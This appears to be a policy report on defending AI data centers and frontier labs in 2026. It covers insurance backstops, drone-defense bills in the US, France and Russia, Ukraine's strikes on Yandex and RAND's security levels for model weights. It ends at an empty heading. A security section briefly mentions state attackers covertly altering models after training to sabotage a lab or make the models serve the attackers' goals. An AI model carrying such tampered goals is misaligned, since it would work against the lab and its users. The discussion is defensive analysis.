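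According to Sellers, no ship had used the program two months after its launch. It covered only ships under American naval escort, and the navy had guided just two ships through the strait in early May. Shipowners could also buy private cover. Its price for one passage had risen from about 0.1 percent of a ship's value to 2 or 3 percent, about $3 million for a $100 million tanker, but 88 percent of the Lloyd's insurers surveyed were still willing to insure ships' hulls against war. Underwriters told Sellers that ships stayed away because captains and owners would not endanger their crews. Later events fit this explanation. In November, Rashad (2026) reported in *Qatar LNG Exports Hit Busiest Month Since Start of Iran War* that Qatar's gas exports had recovered to their highest level of the war despite a sharp rise in insurance costs.

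This failure is weaker evidence against a backstop for data centers than it may seem. A tanker has a crew to protect and can wait outside the strait, while a data center has few staff and cannot move, so money is a much larger part of what its owner stands to lose. Shipowners could also buy private cover, though it was expensive, whereas large amounts of war cover were unavailable for Gulf data centers. A backstop would therefore probably have a stronger effect on data center developers than on shipowners. That strengthens Harding's case, but it also makes moral hazard a more serious problem.

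The cost to taxpayers could be large. The Center for Global Development's *From Debt Swaps to War Zones* reports that the DFC and its predecessor paid about $1.06 billion in political risk claims between 1971 and 2024 and recovered 96 percent of it, usually from the government that had caused the loss. The think tank considers recovery from Iran impossible. In the example, a single attack would cost $12 billion, more than eleven times what the two agencies paid over that period and nearly twice the $6.4 billion the DFC held for future claims in 2025.

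Israel offers a precedent on land. According to an S&P analysis in the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2026), a government scheme is set to cover property losses directly related to the war. That scheme covers property in territory Israel is also responsible for defending. An American backstop in the Gulf, by contrast, would make the US government pay for losses at sites that depend largely on other governments' air defenses.

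The U.S. government could reduce moral hazard by charging a realistic premium. At the 5 percent rate that Aon quoted in April, the owner in the example would pay $600 million a year for $12 billion of cover. The owner would again have to consider the full danger but would no longer risk ruin. The instruction to insure ships "at a very reasonable price" suggests that a president might prefer to charge less. The government could also require air defenses or blast protection, but the naval escorts show that such a condition can make cover useless if nobody provides the protection.

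Even a generous backstop might do little for a frontier lab that rents its computing power. After a strike on Stargate UAE, most of the payout would go to G42 and the owners of the chips, and OpenAI would still have to wait for replacement capacity.

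## American proposals for defending private data centers

Insurance pays for damage after an attack, but American law leaves preventing the attack almost entirely to public authorities. Federal agencies, and state and local police with federal training, may jam, seize or shoot down a threatening drone. A company may watch the sky over its data center with cameras, radar and microphones, but guards who jammed or shot down a drone could be breaking federal laws against destroying aircraft and intercepting communications. CBS News reports that lawmakers and security officials see a persistent gap, because owners are responsible for securing critical sites but often have no authority to stop a threat from the air.

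The police are unlikely to fill this gap soon. Only 46 agencies had staff with the required training by July 2026, according to *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, a letter for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026). The country has about 18,000 police agencies. A trained officer would also have to be at the data center already, because a small drone flying at 20 meters a second covers two kilometers in 100 seconds.

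In May 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed letting owners of certain sites apply for zones that most drones may not enter. The FAA (2026) lists information technology sites as eligible, a category that includes big data centers according to Autonomy Global's *BREAKING Rulemaking Watch*. A zone would help guards tell a hostile drone from a hobbyist's, but they still could not jam or capture a hostile one, as AVweb's *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* notes. The owner would have to show that the site needs a zone, describe nearby drone flights over the previous 24 months and keep monitoring such flights.

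The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute, considers this too demanding because owners would have to prove dangers the government already recognizes, and reveal their security measures in doing so (FDD 2026). Four civil liberties groups, in *Comments of the American Civil Liberties Union, Center for Democracy and Technology* (2026), accept that drones threaten some sites but want the FAA to avoid overbroad restrictions. Unmanned Systems Technology expected the final rule in February 2027 at the earliest (*Preparing Critical Infrastructure Operators for Section 2209*).

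### A declared policy of retaliation

Emily Harding's commentary for CSIS, which also suggested a government backstop for war losses, proposes deterring attacks. Harding wants the United States to declare that it will view an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the country, and to meet the first test of this policy with decisive force. The declaration would not name the companies it covered, so it could discourage attacks on many of them without obliging the government to defend any particular one. The companies would owe nothing in return, while taxpayers would pay for the protection and soldiers would take the risk. There is no sign that the government has adopted the idea.

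Such a policy could cover the Gulf, where the attacks on American data centers have happened, but it would probably not have prevented them, because Iran was already at war with the United States. The Associated Press counted more than 115 drone or missile strikes through August in which Iran and its allied militias damaged military bases and other sites with American equipment, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). A government willing to attack American bases would have been unlikely to spare Amazon's data centers just because Washington had declared them equally important. The policy might work better against a state at peace with the United States that was considering sabotaging an American lab, provided investigators could prove who was responsible.

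The policy's vagueness helps the government but makes the policy less useful to companies. A bank that lends for a data center cannot rely on protection if the government may later decide that the policy does not apply. If companies did rely on it, the policy would work like free insurance and encourage them to build in more dangerous places.

Harding's principle could also widen a war. If an enemy damaged one server hall, a president who had promised decisive force would have to attack or break the promise. Other states could adopt the same rule. On March 11, a strike hit a Tehran data center linked to Bank Sepah and disrupted Iranian soldiers' pay. Under the same principle, Iran could have called this an attack on the nation.

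Harding argues that Iran and Russia already ignore the distinction between companies and combatants, so companies are in danger whatever Washington declares. That is a good reason to protect them, but it does not show that threatening retaliation would deter attacks.

The better intelligence sharing that Harding requests would be cheaper and much less risky. Many technology companies employ people with security clearances, who report that the information they receive is often sparse, inconsistent or late. A day's warning could not save a building, but it would give a lab time to copy a training run to another site and move its customers' workloads elsewhere.

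### A sector of their own

The American government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and handles data centers mainly through the information technology sector. On April 29, 2026, a subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee considered making data centers a separate sector. The subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, said the current system does not make clear which agency should understand the risk, work with the industry or lead the response to an attack, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*.

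Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a retired rear admiral, suggested a sector that combined data centers and cloud providers. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a broadband industry group, saw a benefit in a separate council to coordinate their security. Scott Algeier, who runs a center where technology companies share information about threats, was less enthusiastic and said that data centers were already part of the critical infrastructure discussions.

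Companies in a designated sector can get threat intelligence, security software and help responding to incidents, often free of charge, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Taxpayers pay for these services. The designation would not place an air defense unit beside a data center or let the center's guards shoot at drones.

The duties would come from standards that some supporters want to attach. According to Nimitz Tech (2026), Montgomery said that before construction begins, a data center should have protection against drones, standoff distances (open ground that keeps attackers away from the buildings), and rules for cybersecurity and suppliers. Owners would presumably pay for these measures. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) also calls for federal standards. It estimates that by 2030 the country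 needs to spend at least $2 billion more than currently projected on cyber and physical defenses, and at least $500 billion more on AI computing.

Two billion dollars is 0.4 percent of $500 billion, so companies in a commercial race would probably worry more about delay than about the cost. Open ground around a building requires a larger site and perhaps new permits. A standard that applied only to new buildings would favor the labs that already had the most computing power.

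Much of the help would come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Montgomery told the subcommittee that staff cuts had weakened CISA's work with industry. CISA had also been studying how a data center failure could spread to hospitals and other services, but Bloomberg Government reported that this work stopped during a partial government shutdown. Priority access to CISA would do little for a company if the agency lacked the staff to help.

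The hearing did not produce a designation. In August, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a wider AI sector that would include frontier models, model weights and chips as well as data centers. This would suit labs better, because a lab that rents its computing power benefits only indirectly from help given to the data center's owner. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop he expected agencies to fight over which of them should lead the new sector.

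ANCHOR-CI, a program the department introduced in July, may offer a quicker way. It lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so a lab could seek to be added without waiting for Congress or its competitors. If large customers came to value that status, rival labs would have a commercial reason to seek it too.

### Private powers to stop drones

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, wants to let owners defend their own sites. Under his *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to consult the Secretary of Energy and designate the site as high-risk. The owner's staff or contractors would then need federal training and certification. They could use only equipment on an approved federal list, would have to coordinate with the FAA, and could act only against a "credible threat" to the site.

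In return, the bill would exempt them from federal laws on destroying aircraft, hacking and intercepting communications. It would also protect them from civil and criminal claims, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct. The powers would end on September 30, 2031.

The bill requires the government to cover nuclear power stations and key parts of the electricity grid but does not mention data centers. Cotton told the Daily Caller News Foundation that large AI data centers could qualify because of their electricity use and their economic or security importance (*New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers*). Representative Matt Van Epps introduced the House version of the *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* on June 9. Both bills went to committee, and neither is known to have come to a vote.

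Van Epps said the equipment could include jammers, nets, guns and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. These weapons work best against small drones and would do little against cruise missiles like those Iran fired at Bahrain in July. But small drones are a realistic danger in the United States. Brandon Archuleta, a former army officer, mentioned to Newsweek Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in 2025, in which trucks carried small drones deep into Russia to attack its bombers. A state could attack a data center in Texas the same way and deny responsibility. Certified guards at the site would have a much better chance of stopping such an attack than police driving there.

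Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American nonprofit, objects that the bill would give a state power to companies with profit motives and little public accountability. She also worries that automated systems could bring down drones without a human decision.

These defenses pose a serious risk to bystanders, because a damaged drone can fall on a road and a jammer can disrupt other people's radio equipment. Someone injured by a falling drone could sue the company only for gross negligence or willful misconduct, so the company would have less reason to hold fire when the threat was doubtful. The bill requires regular reports to Congress on how owners use these powers, but part of each report would be classified, and the bill does not expressly require a public account of each shooting.

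Randolph also calls the arrangement a "federally subsidized security perimeter" for some of the richest companies in technology. The bill authorizes $250 million in grants for fiscal years 2027 through 2031, to be shared among all the high-risk sites. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of a single $30 billion campus, so the grants would hardly change what Amazon or Microsoft spends on protection, though they could matter to a small electricity company. Congress could answer most of this objection by denying grants to the largest companies while still letting them apply for the powers.

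The companies' main gain would be the legal protection, which they cannot buy. The lab renting the data center would also benefit if the guards prevented a long shutdown, but the owner would decide whether to train them and apply for certification.

### The annual defense bill

Cotton's proposal builds on counter-drone measures that Congress passed in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. The House passed its version of the 2027 bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Senate Democrats blocked the bill that month over the Iran war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). By October 15, only a committee had passed the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

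The House version would bar companies that lease military land for commercial data centers from installing certain circuit boards, chips and other components that the Pentagon considers a security risk because of where they were made. The Army warned that the restriction could jeopardize more than $1.3 billion of planned private investment, according to the Newsmax report *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026).

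A company that built on a base might benefit from the military's guards and drone defenses, so leasing the land could be an indirect way to get state protection. Under the component rule, though, the company would have to pay for different equipment, and if replacements were scarce, it might open later than a competitor on private land.

Other provisions concern information sharing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) supports a section of the House bill that would postpone the expiration of a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information from December 2026 to 2035. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed an amendment on collaboration against adversarial threats and AI security risks. Its text in the Congressional Record begins by defining antitrust law, so it may be meant to let competing labs share warnings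 without being accused of collusion. None of these provisions would make anyone responsible for shooting down drones over private data centers.

In November, without waiting for the bill, five federal departments in the Trump administration agreed on a common way to evaluate and deploy counter-drone equipment, according to *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* (Singsit, 2026). The agreement concerns how federal agencies work together, so a company would benefit only if one of them came to its defense.

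### Britain and France

Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, about a year and a half before Iran attacked Amazon's sites in the Gulf. The government offered them closer contact with its security agencies and support in emergencies. In April 2026 it was still considering new cybersecurity requirements for them, according to Bloomberg Government. An American company looking at Britain's experience might reasonably welcome designation but want to know first what duties might follow.

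In August 2026 France's parliament gave operators more direct powers, allowing approved operators of critical infrastructure and their contractors to detect, jam and shoot down drones near designated sites, according to Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026). The law followed a series of drone flights over sensitive places, including a nuclear submarine base. A senior official said the government wanted an expanded list of vital sites equipped by 2027. The government's testing program had catalogued 17 counter-drone systems.

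| Country | Who may stop a drone at a private site | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| United States now | Federal agencies and trained police | Largely set its own security standards |
| United States under Cotton's bill | Also the owner's certified staff and contractors | Train staff, use approved equipment, coordinate with the FAA |
| Britain | Public authorities | Follow any new cybersecurity rules |
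| France | Also approved operators and their contractors | Obtain approval and stay within the area around a designated site |

The French law resembles Cotton's bill, but the objection about subsidies is weaker in France. Reuters's examples of operators that might receive equipment are the power company EDF and the railway SNCF, both owned by the French state. If the state paid for their jammers, it would be protecting public property, whereas American taxpayers would be helping to protect privately owned buildings.

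In August a drone carrying explosives turned up near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle airport. The German government blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Some European utilities have asked for permission to shoot drones down themselves, but Reuters found that rules vary widely and that companies are unsure who may order a response and who is liable if a falling drone hurts somebody. Powers like those in France would therefore be less useful to a company without a clear rule on liability, which Cotton's bill tries to provide.

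### What the companies asked for

American AI companies have publicly asked for much less physical protection than others propose for them. None of the four witnesses the House Committee on Homeland Security listed for its April hearing came from a cloud provider or a frontier lab. That month, AWS declined to comment to Bloomberg Government, and the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, did not respond to its request. A list of documents in the Federal Register (2026) shows that the data center operator QTS corresponded with the FAA about the agency's proposed drone zones, but not whether QTS supported them.

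OpenAI has been more interested in building and selling computing power. In comments to the White House in October 2025, it asked for investment in manufacturing, easier energy rules, help with training workers and government use of frontier AI for national security (OpenAI, 2025). It did not mention air defense, which is unsurprising because the comments predated Iran's attacks.

A letter to congressional leaders on May 26, 2026 is better evidence, because Iran had by then threatened OpenAI's campus in Abu Dhabi. In the letter, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the government to secure "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and technicians for running frontier models (Lehane, 2026). Lehane compared this supply to the country's emergency oil reserve. It could help the government keep using AI in a crisis and would also create demand for OpenAI's models.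 Lehane did not ask anyone to defend OpenAI's own data centers from attack.

In an open letter in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies asked for collective action on security and warned that organizations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They were mainly concerned about hacking of hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure, rather than missile attacks on their own buildings.

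The Chamber of Commerce has come closer to asking for drone defense. Its letter, by Crenshaw and Roberti, asks the government to open more training sites for police and to confirm that companies may use sensors that pick up a drone's radio signals, as long as the sensors do not capture sensitive information. But the letter does not ask for companies to be allowed to shoot at drones, and the Chamber speaks for American business in general, including power companies and ports.

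The companies may be making other requests in private, since asking publicly for air defense would reveal a weakness to customers and enemies. They may also want to avoid the conditions that come with protection, or think an attack inside the United States is unlikely. Their public requests don't show which explanation is right, but they provide little evidence that fear of attack has driven labs to seek state protection.

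Larry Fink, the chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, has been more open about the danger. In May he asked how the industry would protect data centers costing $50 billion or $75 billion, and worried that a domestic terrorist might attack one with a $3,000 drone. A consortium that includes BlackRock had agreed in 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers, so Fink was speaking for people who could lose their own buildings in an attack.

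## Russia's decree on operators that fail to protect their sites

On August 24, 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed Decree No. 604, which lets the Russian government put a company's property under temporary state management if the company fails to secure critical infrastructure, including against drones. American proposals, by contrast, mostly offer data center owners help, with a few duties attached.

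The decree followed attacks on refineries and warehouses. According to The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet, the Financial Times counted at least 194 successful Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian refineries in the first half of 2026, eleven times the rate of a year earlier. Between mid-July and mid-August, drones also hit 21 facilities of the online retailer Wildberries. By December, Putin had explicitly extended the decree to private data centers.

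### How temporary management works

An owner can lose control of a site for taking security measures late or not at all, breaking security requirements, endangering the site, or failing to repair it promptly. Polina Bardina, a Russian lawyer, notes in a legal briefing (2026) that ineffective defenses against drones can count as endangering the site. The state could therefore treat an owner whose defenses failed like one who bought none.

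The decree covers sites in energy, industry, communications, utilities, transport and logistics, plus any other site that the authorities consider especially important to security, the economy or daily life. The government needs only the president's instruction to act. The federal property agency, Rosimushchestvo, then becomes the manager unless the government picks someone else. The manager has an owner's powers, except that it cannot sell the property. Management has no time limit and can extend to everything the company has in Russia, including its shares in other firms. According to Bardina's briefing, the rules also apply to foreign parent companies.

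Officials deny that this is nationalization. Putin said on September 1 that owners who take the necessary measures have nothing to fear, and Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov promised no "mass application". Experts still called it "hybrid nationalisation", according to *Putin signs decree allowing state seizure of businesses hit by drone strikes* (Poukhli, 2026). Their suspicion has some basis, since Danone's Russian business and the brewer Baltika both changed owners after a period of temporary management, as the Russian outlet The Bell notes in a report cited by *Here's what we know about Putin's decree empowering the Russian state* (Meduza, 2026). But the state had previously used temporary management only against the assets of foreign companies, so those cases are limited evidence of what Russian owners can expect.

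The decree does not set out which defenses are good enough, how fast an owner must repair damage or who pays. A fuel industry source complained to the business daily Kommersant that the decree also fails to divide responsibility between refinery owners and the Defense Ministry. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov blamed the owners, who he said "often don't pay proper attention to security measures".

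This vagueness could defeat the decree's purpose. Suppose a data center worth 100 has a 10 percent chance each year of suffering a strike that costs the owner 40. Nets and barriers would cost 3 a year and cut the chance to 8 percent. Without a decree, the owner would not buy them, because they would reduce the expected annual loss only from 4 to 3.2. If the state seizes unprotected sites after a strike, the owner loses the full 100, and the expected loss without nets rises to 10 a year. The owner then buys the nets, because the total with them is only 6.2. But if the state also seizes sites where the nets failed, an owner with nets expects to lose 8 a year and still pays 3 for them, a total of 11, so going without nets is better. The threat of seizure therefore encourages owners to buy weak but useful defenses only if they know the state won't seize a site that has them.

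### How exposed the data centers were

The decree's list includes communications facilities, and its open-ended final category could cover almost any large data center. Market participants told Kommersant that the decree applies to data centers that government bodies, banks and national operators depend on, according to a summary of Kommersant's report by the marketing news site Sostav (2026). The owners of these data centers must show that they have physical security, protection against drones, backup communications and resistance to cyberattacks.

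Russia's data centers were badly placed for a drone war. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the country had 181 data centers in February 2026. A source told Kommersant that 80 to 90 percent of commercial capacity is in the European part of the country, mainly in Moscow and St. Petersburg. As early as 2023, Russian media reported that some companies were considering moving data from the Moscow area to sites east of the Urals, partly because of drone attacks on the capital.

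Three years later, most of the capacity was still in the west. Moving a data center is expensive, and distance now gives less protection than it did in 2023. The Insider reports that a strike in August 2026 hit a facility of the retailer Ozon in Orenburg, near the southern end of the Urals.

Russia had also attacked data centers in Ukraine, including a major data center in Kyiv that was damaged in a July strike, which forced several internet providers to suspend some or all of their services. In late September, Russia carried out a series of strikes on data centers and communications hubs, according to Radio Svoboda (2026), the Russian service of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Ukraine had reduced the possible damage by storing critical data on servers in allied European countries.

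### What operators and customers did

Some operators began to reinforce the equipment outside their buildings soon after the decree. Nikita Tsaplin, who runs the hosting company RUVDS, told Kommersant that until recently the industry had not considered protection from air attack a necessary part of a data center. Konstantin Renzyaev, the head of the IT company CorpSoft24, said that large data centers already had good cybersecurity, so most of the new effort was going into physical protection. Tsaplin expected capital costs, and eventually customers' prices, to rise significantly.

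At least one customer had asked for such protection a month before the decree. On July 23 VSK, one of Russia's largest insurers, invited data centers to bid to house 50 racks of its servers, preferably in or near Moscow. The technology news site CNews (2026) reported that resistance to drone attacks was the key requirement. VSK asked for structures that would catch a drone before it reached the building and for ventilation passages with bends that weaken a blast wave. The data center also had to withstand the explosion of 80 kilograms of TNT, roughly what a long-range attack drone can carry.

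VSK's request shows that the market can produce some hardening without a threat of seizure. If enough customers pay more for a protected site, its owner can recover the cost of the concrete. But 50 racks is a small order, and VSK was only gathering information from possible suppliers. A customer that keeps copies of its data elsewhere may also prefer a cheaper building.

In a leaked document cited by Antoniuk, the oil company Rosneft acknowledged that nets and barriers could not guarantee a site's safety from explosions or debris. To stop drones farther away, operators would need jammers or weapons, and Russian law gave them little access to either.

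According to The Bell, only certain state agencies, departmental security services and private security guards may jam or destroy a drone. In practice, a company had to hire licensed guards and then get permission to switch on a jammer. That permission required the Defense Ministry's approval, a ruling from the State Radio Frequency Commission and registration with the communications regulator. A company could therefore lose its property for failing to stop drones while it waited for permission to jam them.

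The government had begun to relax these restrictions. By late August it had allowed some companies to acquire radar, electronic warfare equipment and anti-aircraft systems, according to Nasha Niva (2026), a Belarusian news outlet. Alexey Lukatsky of the Russian cybersecurity company Positive Technologies told the state news service Vesti (2026) in October that private companies did not have specialists who could run air defenses. Data centers were still relying on metal grilles. Lukatsky expected private jammers and anti-drone guns to appear if the law allowed a market for them, but thought protection against missiles would still require conventional air defense.

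Private operators would have to compete with an army at war for trained people. Five people per post is a reasonable minimum for keeping watch day and night, allowing for leave and illness. At that rate, two posts at each of 181 data centers would take more than 1,800 people. The same problem would arise on a smaller scale under Cotton's bill in the United States, which also depends on trained and certified staff.

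### The strikes of October 2026

Ukraine began hitting Russia's largest technology companies less than seven weeks after Putin signed the decree. The dates below come from ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

| Date | Place | Owner or main user | What was there, or what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo | Yandex | Two of the company's three supercomputers |
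| October 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | A 63-megawatt site; several modules disabled, according to the drones' maker |
| October 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Complete halt |
| October 14 | Balakovo | Sberbank | The bank's data center and AI hub |
| October 18 | St. Petersburg | VKontakte | A data center serving the social network |

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, a taxi service and a cloud business. After the third strike, people in dozens of Russian cities and in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia could not order taxis or use banking services, according to the Associated Press's *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026). Yandex told cloud customers that its remaining systems were unstable and that they should use any other recovery plan they had, the trade site ServerNews (2026) reported.

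Yandex had practiced for losing one of its six data centers, but it lost the use of three important ones in four days. Amazon's backup zones in the Gulf had failed for the same reason. Russia's rules on keeping data at home made recovery harder because companies could not use data centers abroad.

These strikes came too soon after the decree to be a fair test of it, but they show how much protection depended on the state's air defenses. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told reporters that Russia had too few air defenses for such a large country. No defense that Yandex could legally have bought and staffed by October would have made up for that shortage.

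Kommersant (2026) estimated that Yandex had lost about 115 megawatts of capacity. Demand in Russia already exceeded supply by 150 to 200 megawatts. If Yandex tried to replace all of it, the shortage would grow to 265 to 315 megawatts. Customers urgently looked for private, modular or distributed facilities. The government offered subsidized loans, encouraged building in other regions and worked on protection with the Defense Ministry.

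Officials also changed their tone slightly. On October 14 Peskov acknowledged that protecting data centers was expensive and said the authorities were talking with businesses, according to a Vesti headline. The business news site BFM.ru (2026) reported that the digital ministry had then prepared recommendations for three categories of data center, and that it suggested nets for existing sites. This guidance could make the August decree more predictable if the state agreed not to seize data centers whose owners followed it.

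### From protecting a site to surrendering capacity

On November 2 Putin signed a second decree, which surprised the market. It gave private data center owners ten days to reserve 10 percent of their space and capacity for Russian online services to use in an emergency. Owners may keep using the reserve until a government commission calls for it. They then have one day to hand it over, at a price no higher than the commission allows, according to the security news site SecurityLab (2026).

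In a market without spare capacity, this means disconnecting customers. Digital minister Maksut Shadayev discussed the possibility with operators on November 6 and suggested that they decide in advance whose services to cut first. Soon afterwards, CNews reported that the ministry had warned operators of temporary management if they refused to create the reserve. A decree on December 7 gave that threat legal force by adding failure to provide the reserve to the grounds for temporary management in Decree No. 604. It did not itself put any data center under state management.

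Private data centers would need at least 1,150 megawatts in total for a reserve of one tenth to replace 115 megawatts after another attack like the one on Yandex. Even then, ordinary servers could not replace Yandex's supercomputers.

The new rule is clearer for operators than the August decree, because they can check whether they have set aside 10 percent. But it also weakens the reward for protecting a site. A company that protects its site well may still have its power and servers after an attack, but the state may then give a tenth of them to the customers of a company that protected its site badly.

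### What a frontier lab could learn from Russia

Yandex and Sberbank both develop AI models, so the October strikes came closer to an attack on an AI developer than Iran's strikes on Amazon did. The October strikes disrupted AI chatbots and Yandex's virtual assistant, Alisa. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, said the damage "effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race". But Russia was already well behind the United States and China, so the strikes did not disable a leading developer. They also appear to be wartime strikes on services that Russia's economy uses, and there is no evidence that Yandex or Sberbank had slowed its AI work beforehand to avoid them.

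The shortage after the strikes would matter more to a frontier lab. A lab that lost its main site would have to look for chips at the same time as its government and many other customers. Under a rule like Russia's, a lab could lose capacity even if no one attacked its data center, and its training run might then have to wait or continue on fewer chips. OpenAI's proposal for a strategic supply of computing power would also give the government capacity in a crisis, but the arrangement would be made in advance and the company could earn money from it.

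Open seizure is much less likely in the United States, where an owner could challenge it in independent courts and demand the compensation that the Constitution requires when the government takes private property for public use. A government that wanted to compel hardening would more plausibly make it a condition of a permit or contract. That could still impose large costs on a lab, but the lab would know the terms before building.

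AI companies can also relocate more easily than Russian operators, whose customers must keep their data in Russia. The Russian government can therefore burden operators without losing many of them to other countries. If Abu Dhabi, which depends on foreign tenants, threatened to take over badly defended data centers, American companies would probably send their next chips elsewhere.

A duty to protect sites that applied equally to every lab in one country would raise their costs without changing how they rank against each other, but it could help labs abroad. Small operators would probably suffer most, because a jammer and its crew cost about the same whether they protect 50 racks or 5,000. A second fuel-industry source told Kommersant that the August decree would in practice threaten only independent refiners and some private regional companies. If data center owners expect the same treatment,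 the decree gives them a reason to sell to a larger or better-connected company before the state steps in.

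## Securing AI models against state hackers

A state can attack an AI lab through its networks, suppliers or staff, where the nets and jammers that protect a data center from drones are no help. It may steal a model's weights, or quietly damage a model to delay the lab's work. These covert attacks are among the milder steps on MAIM's escalation ladder, and a state can deny them more easily than a missile strike.

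### What theft and sabotage do to a race

Stealing a model's weights lets the attacker run the model on its own chips, whereas bombing a data center slows the victim without improving the attacker's own AI. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the thief then needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights.

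Stealing a model can cost a state less than developing one, even if it spends heavily on the theft, because the victim has already paid for the research and training. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) considers state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. Anthropic spent nearly ten times that amount on computing and infrastructure for future models in the first half of 2026.

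A stolen model loses value as the victim and its competitors release better ones, and the thief does not get the victim's researchers. The model would be worth far more if it could do the researchers' work. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models, warns that anyone with such a model and enough computing power might quickly develop much more powerful AI.

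Model theft can slow a commercial race or speed it up. A lead is worth less to a lab if a rival can steal it, so the lab has less reason to pay for one. But a lab whose model has been stolen still has all its chips, and it may hurry to build a better model before the thief catches up. The thief benefits when the victim builds better models quickly, so it has a reason not to destroy the victim's data centers.

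Sabotage delays an AI lab, which may be unable to explain the delay. In *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety and security targets, Anthropic considers the possibility that very sophisticated attackers will one day alter its models after training, to sabotage its work or make the models serve the attackers' goals. If a model then performed badly, the lab might spend weeks looking for a mistake in its own research. It could not tell investors why the release was late, and it would have no evidence for an insurance claim. Hidden sabotage also cannot deter anyone, because a lab that blames its own engineers for a delay does not learn that a state objects to its speed.

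### RAND's five security levels

Labs and researchers now use a scale from RAND's 2024 report to describe security against these attacks. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from frontier labs, and defined each level by the attackers a system should withstand.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
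| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Several people must approve sensitive access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states prioritize | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

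At level 5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Nobody gets unsupervised access, and the lab buys hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources or makes its own. Security takes priority over keeping the system running, so engineers may not plug in an outside device even to fix an urgent fault. RAND judged in 2024 that reaching level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

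The experts disagreed most about the upper security levels. Some thought the measures at level 3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They argued especially about measures that would slow research, such as limiting access to the weights to a few dozen people. If the pessimists are right, a lab that pays for level 5 will get little protection against such an operation.

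The scale also covers only the weights, so a lab could secure them and still lose its methods to a rival. A later RAND report extends the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI progress, which are much harder to contain because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

### Work toward the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, published its first draft standard for level 5 a year later. The draft's acknowledgments list senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI as contributors. The standard assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a state's support, and it aims to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft. The task force wants labs to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

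That may be too late. The standard is mainly for labs close to fully automating AI research, because their best models would be worth more for internal research than for sale. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of security and safety goals, Anthropic considers such automation plausible as soon as early 2027.

Labs have to start preparing before the need is obvious, because some of the preparations take years. They would need buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping and chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Thiergart and colleagues note that chipmakers take years to develop such features, so labs have to ask for them early. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, reports that the team behind the standard is building prototypes of level 5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs.

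Protection against spies can conflict with protection against missiles. The draft standard would keep each group of systems with direct access to the weights in a single building and physically limit how fast data could leave. Staff would have to carry larger transfers out on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions might make it infeasible to train a model across several sites, yet spreading out is one of a lab's best defenses against an attack on its buildings. A lab that fears both threats may have to choose which to prioritize.

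### The cost in research speed

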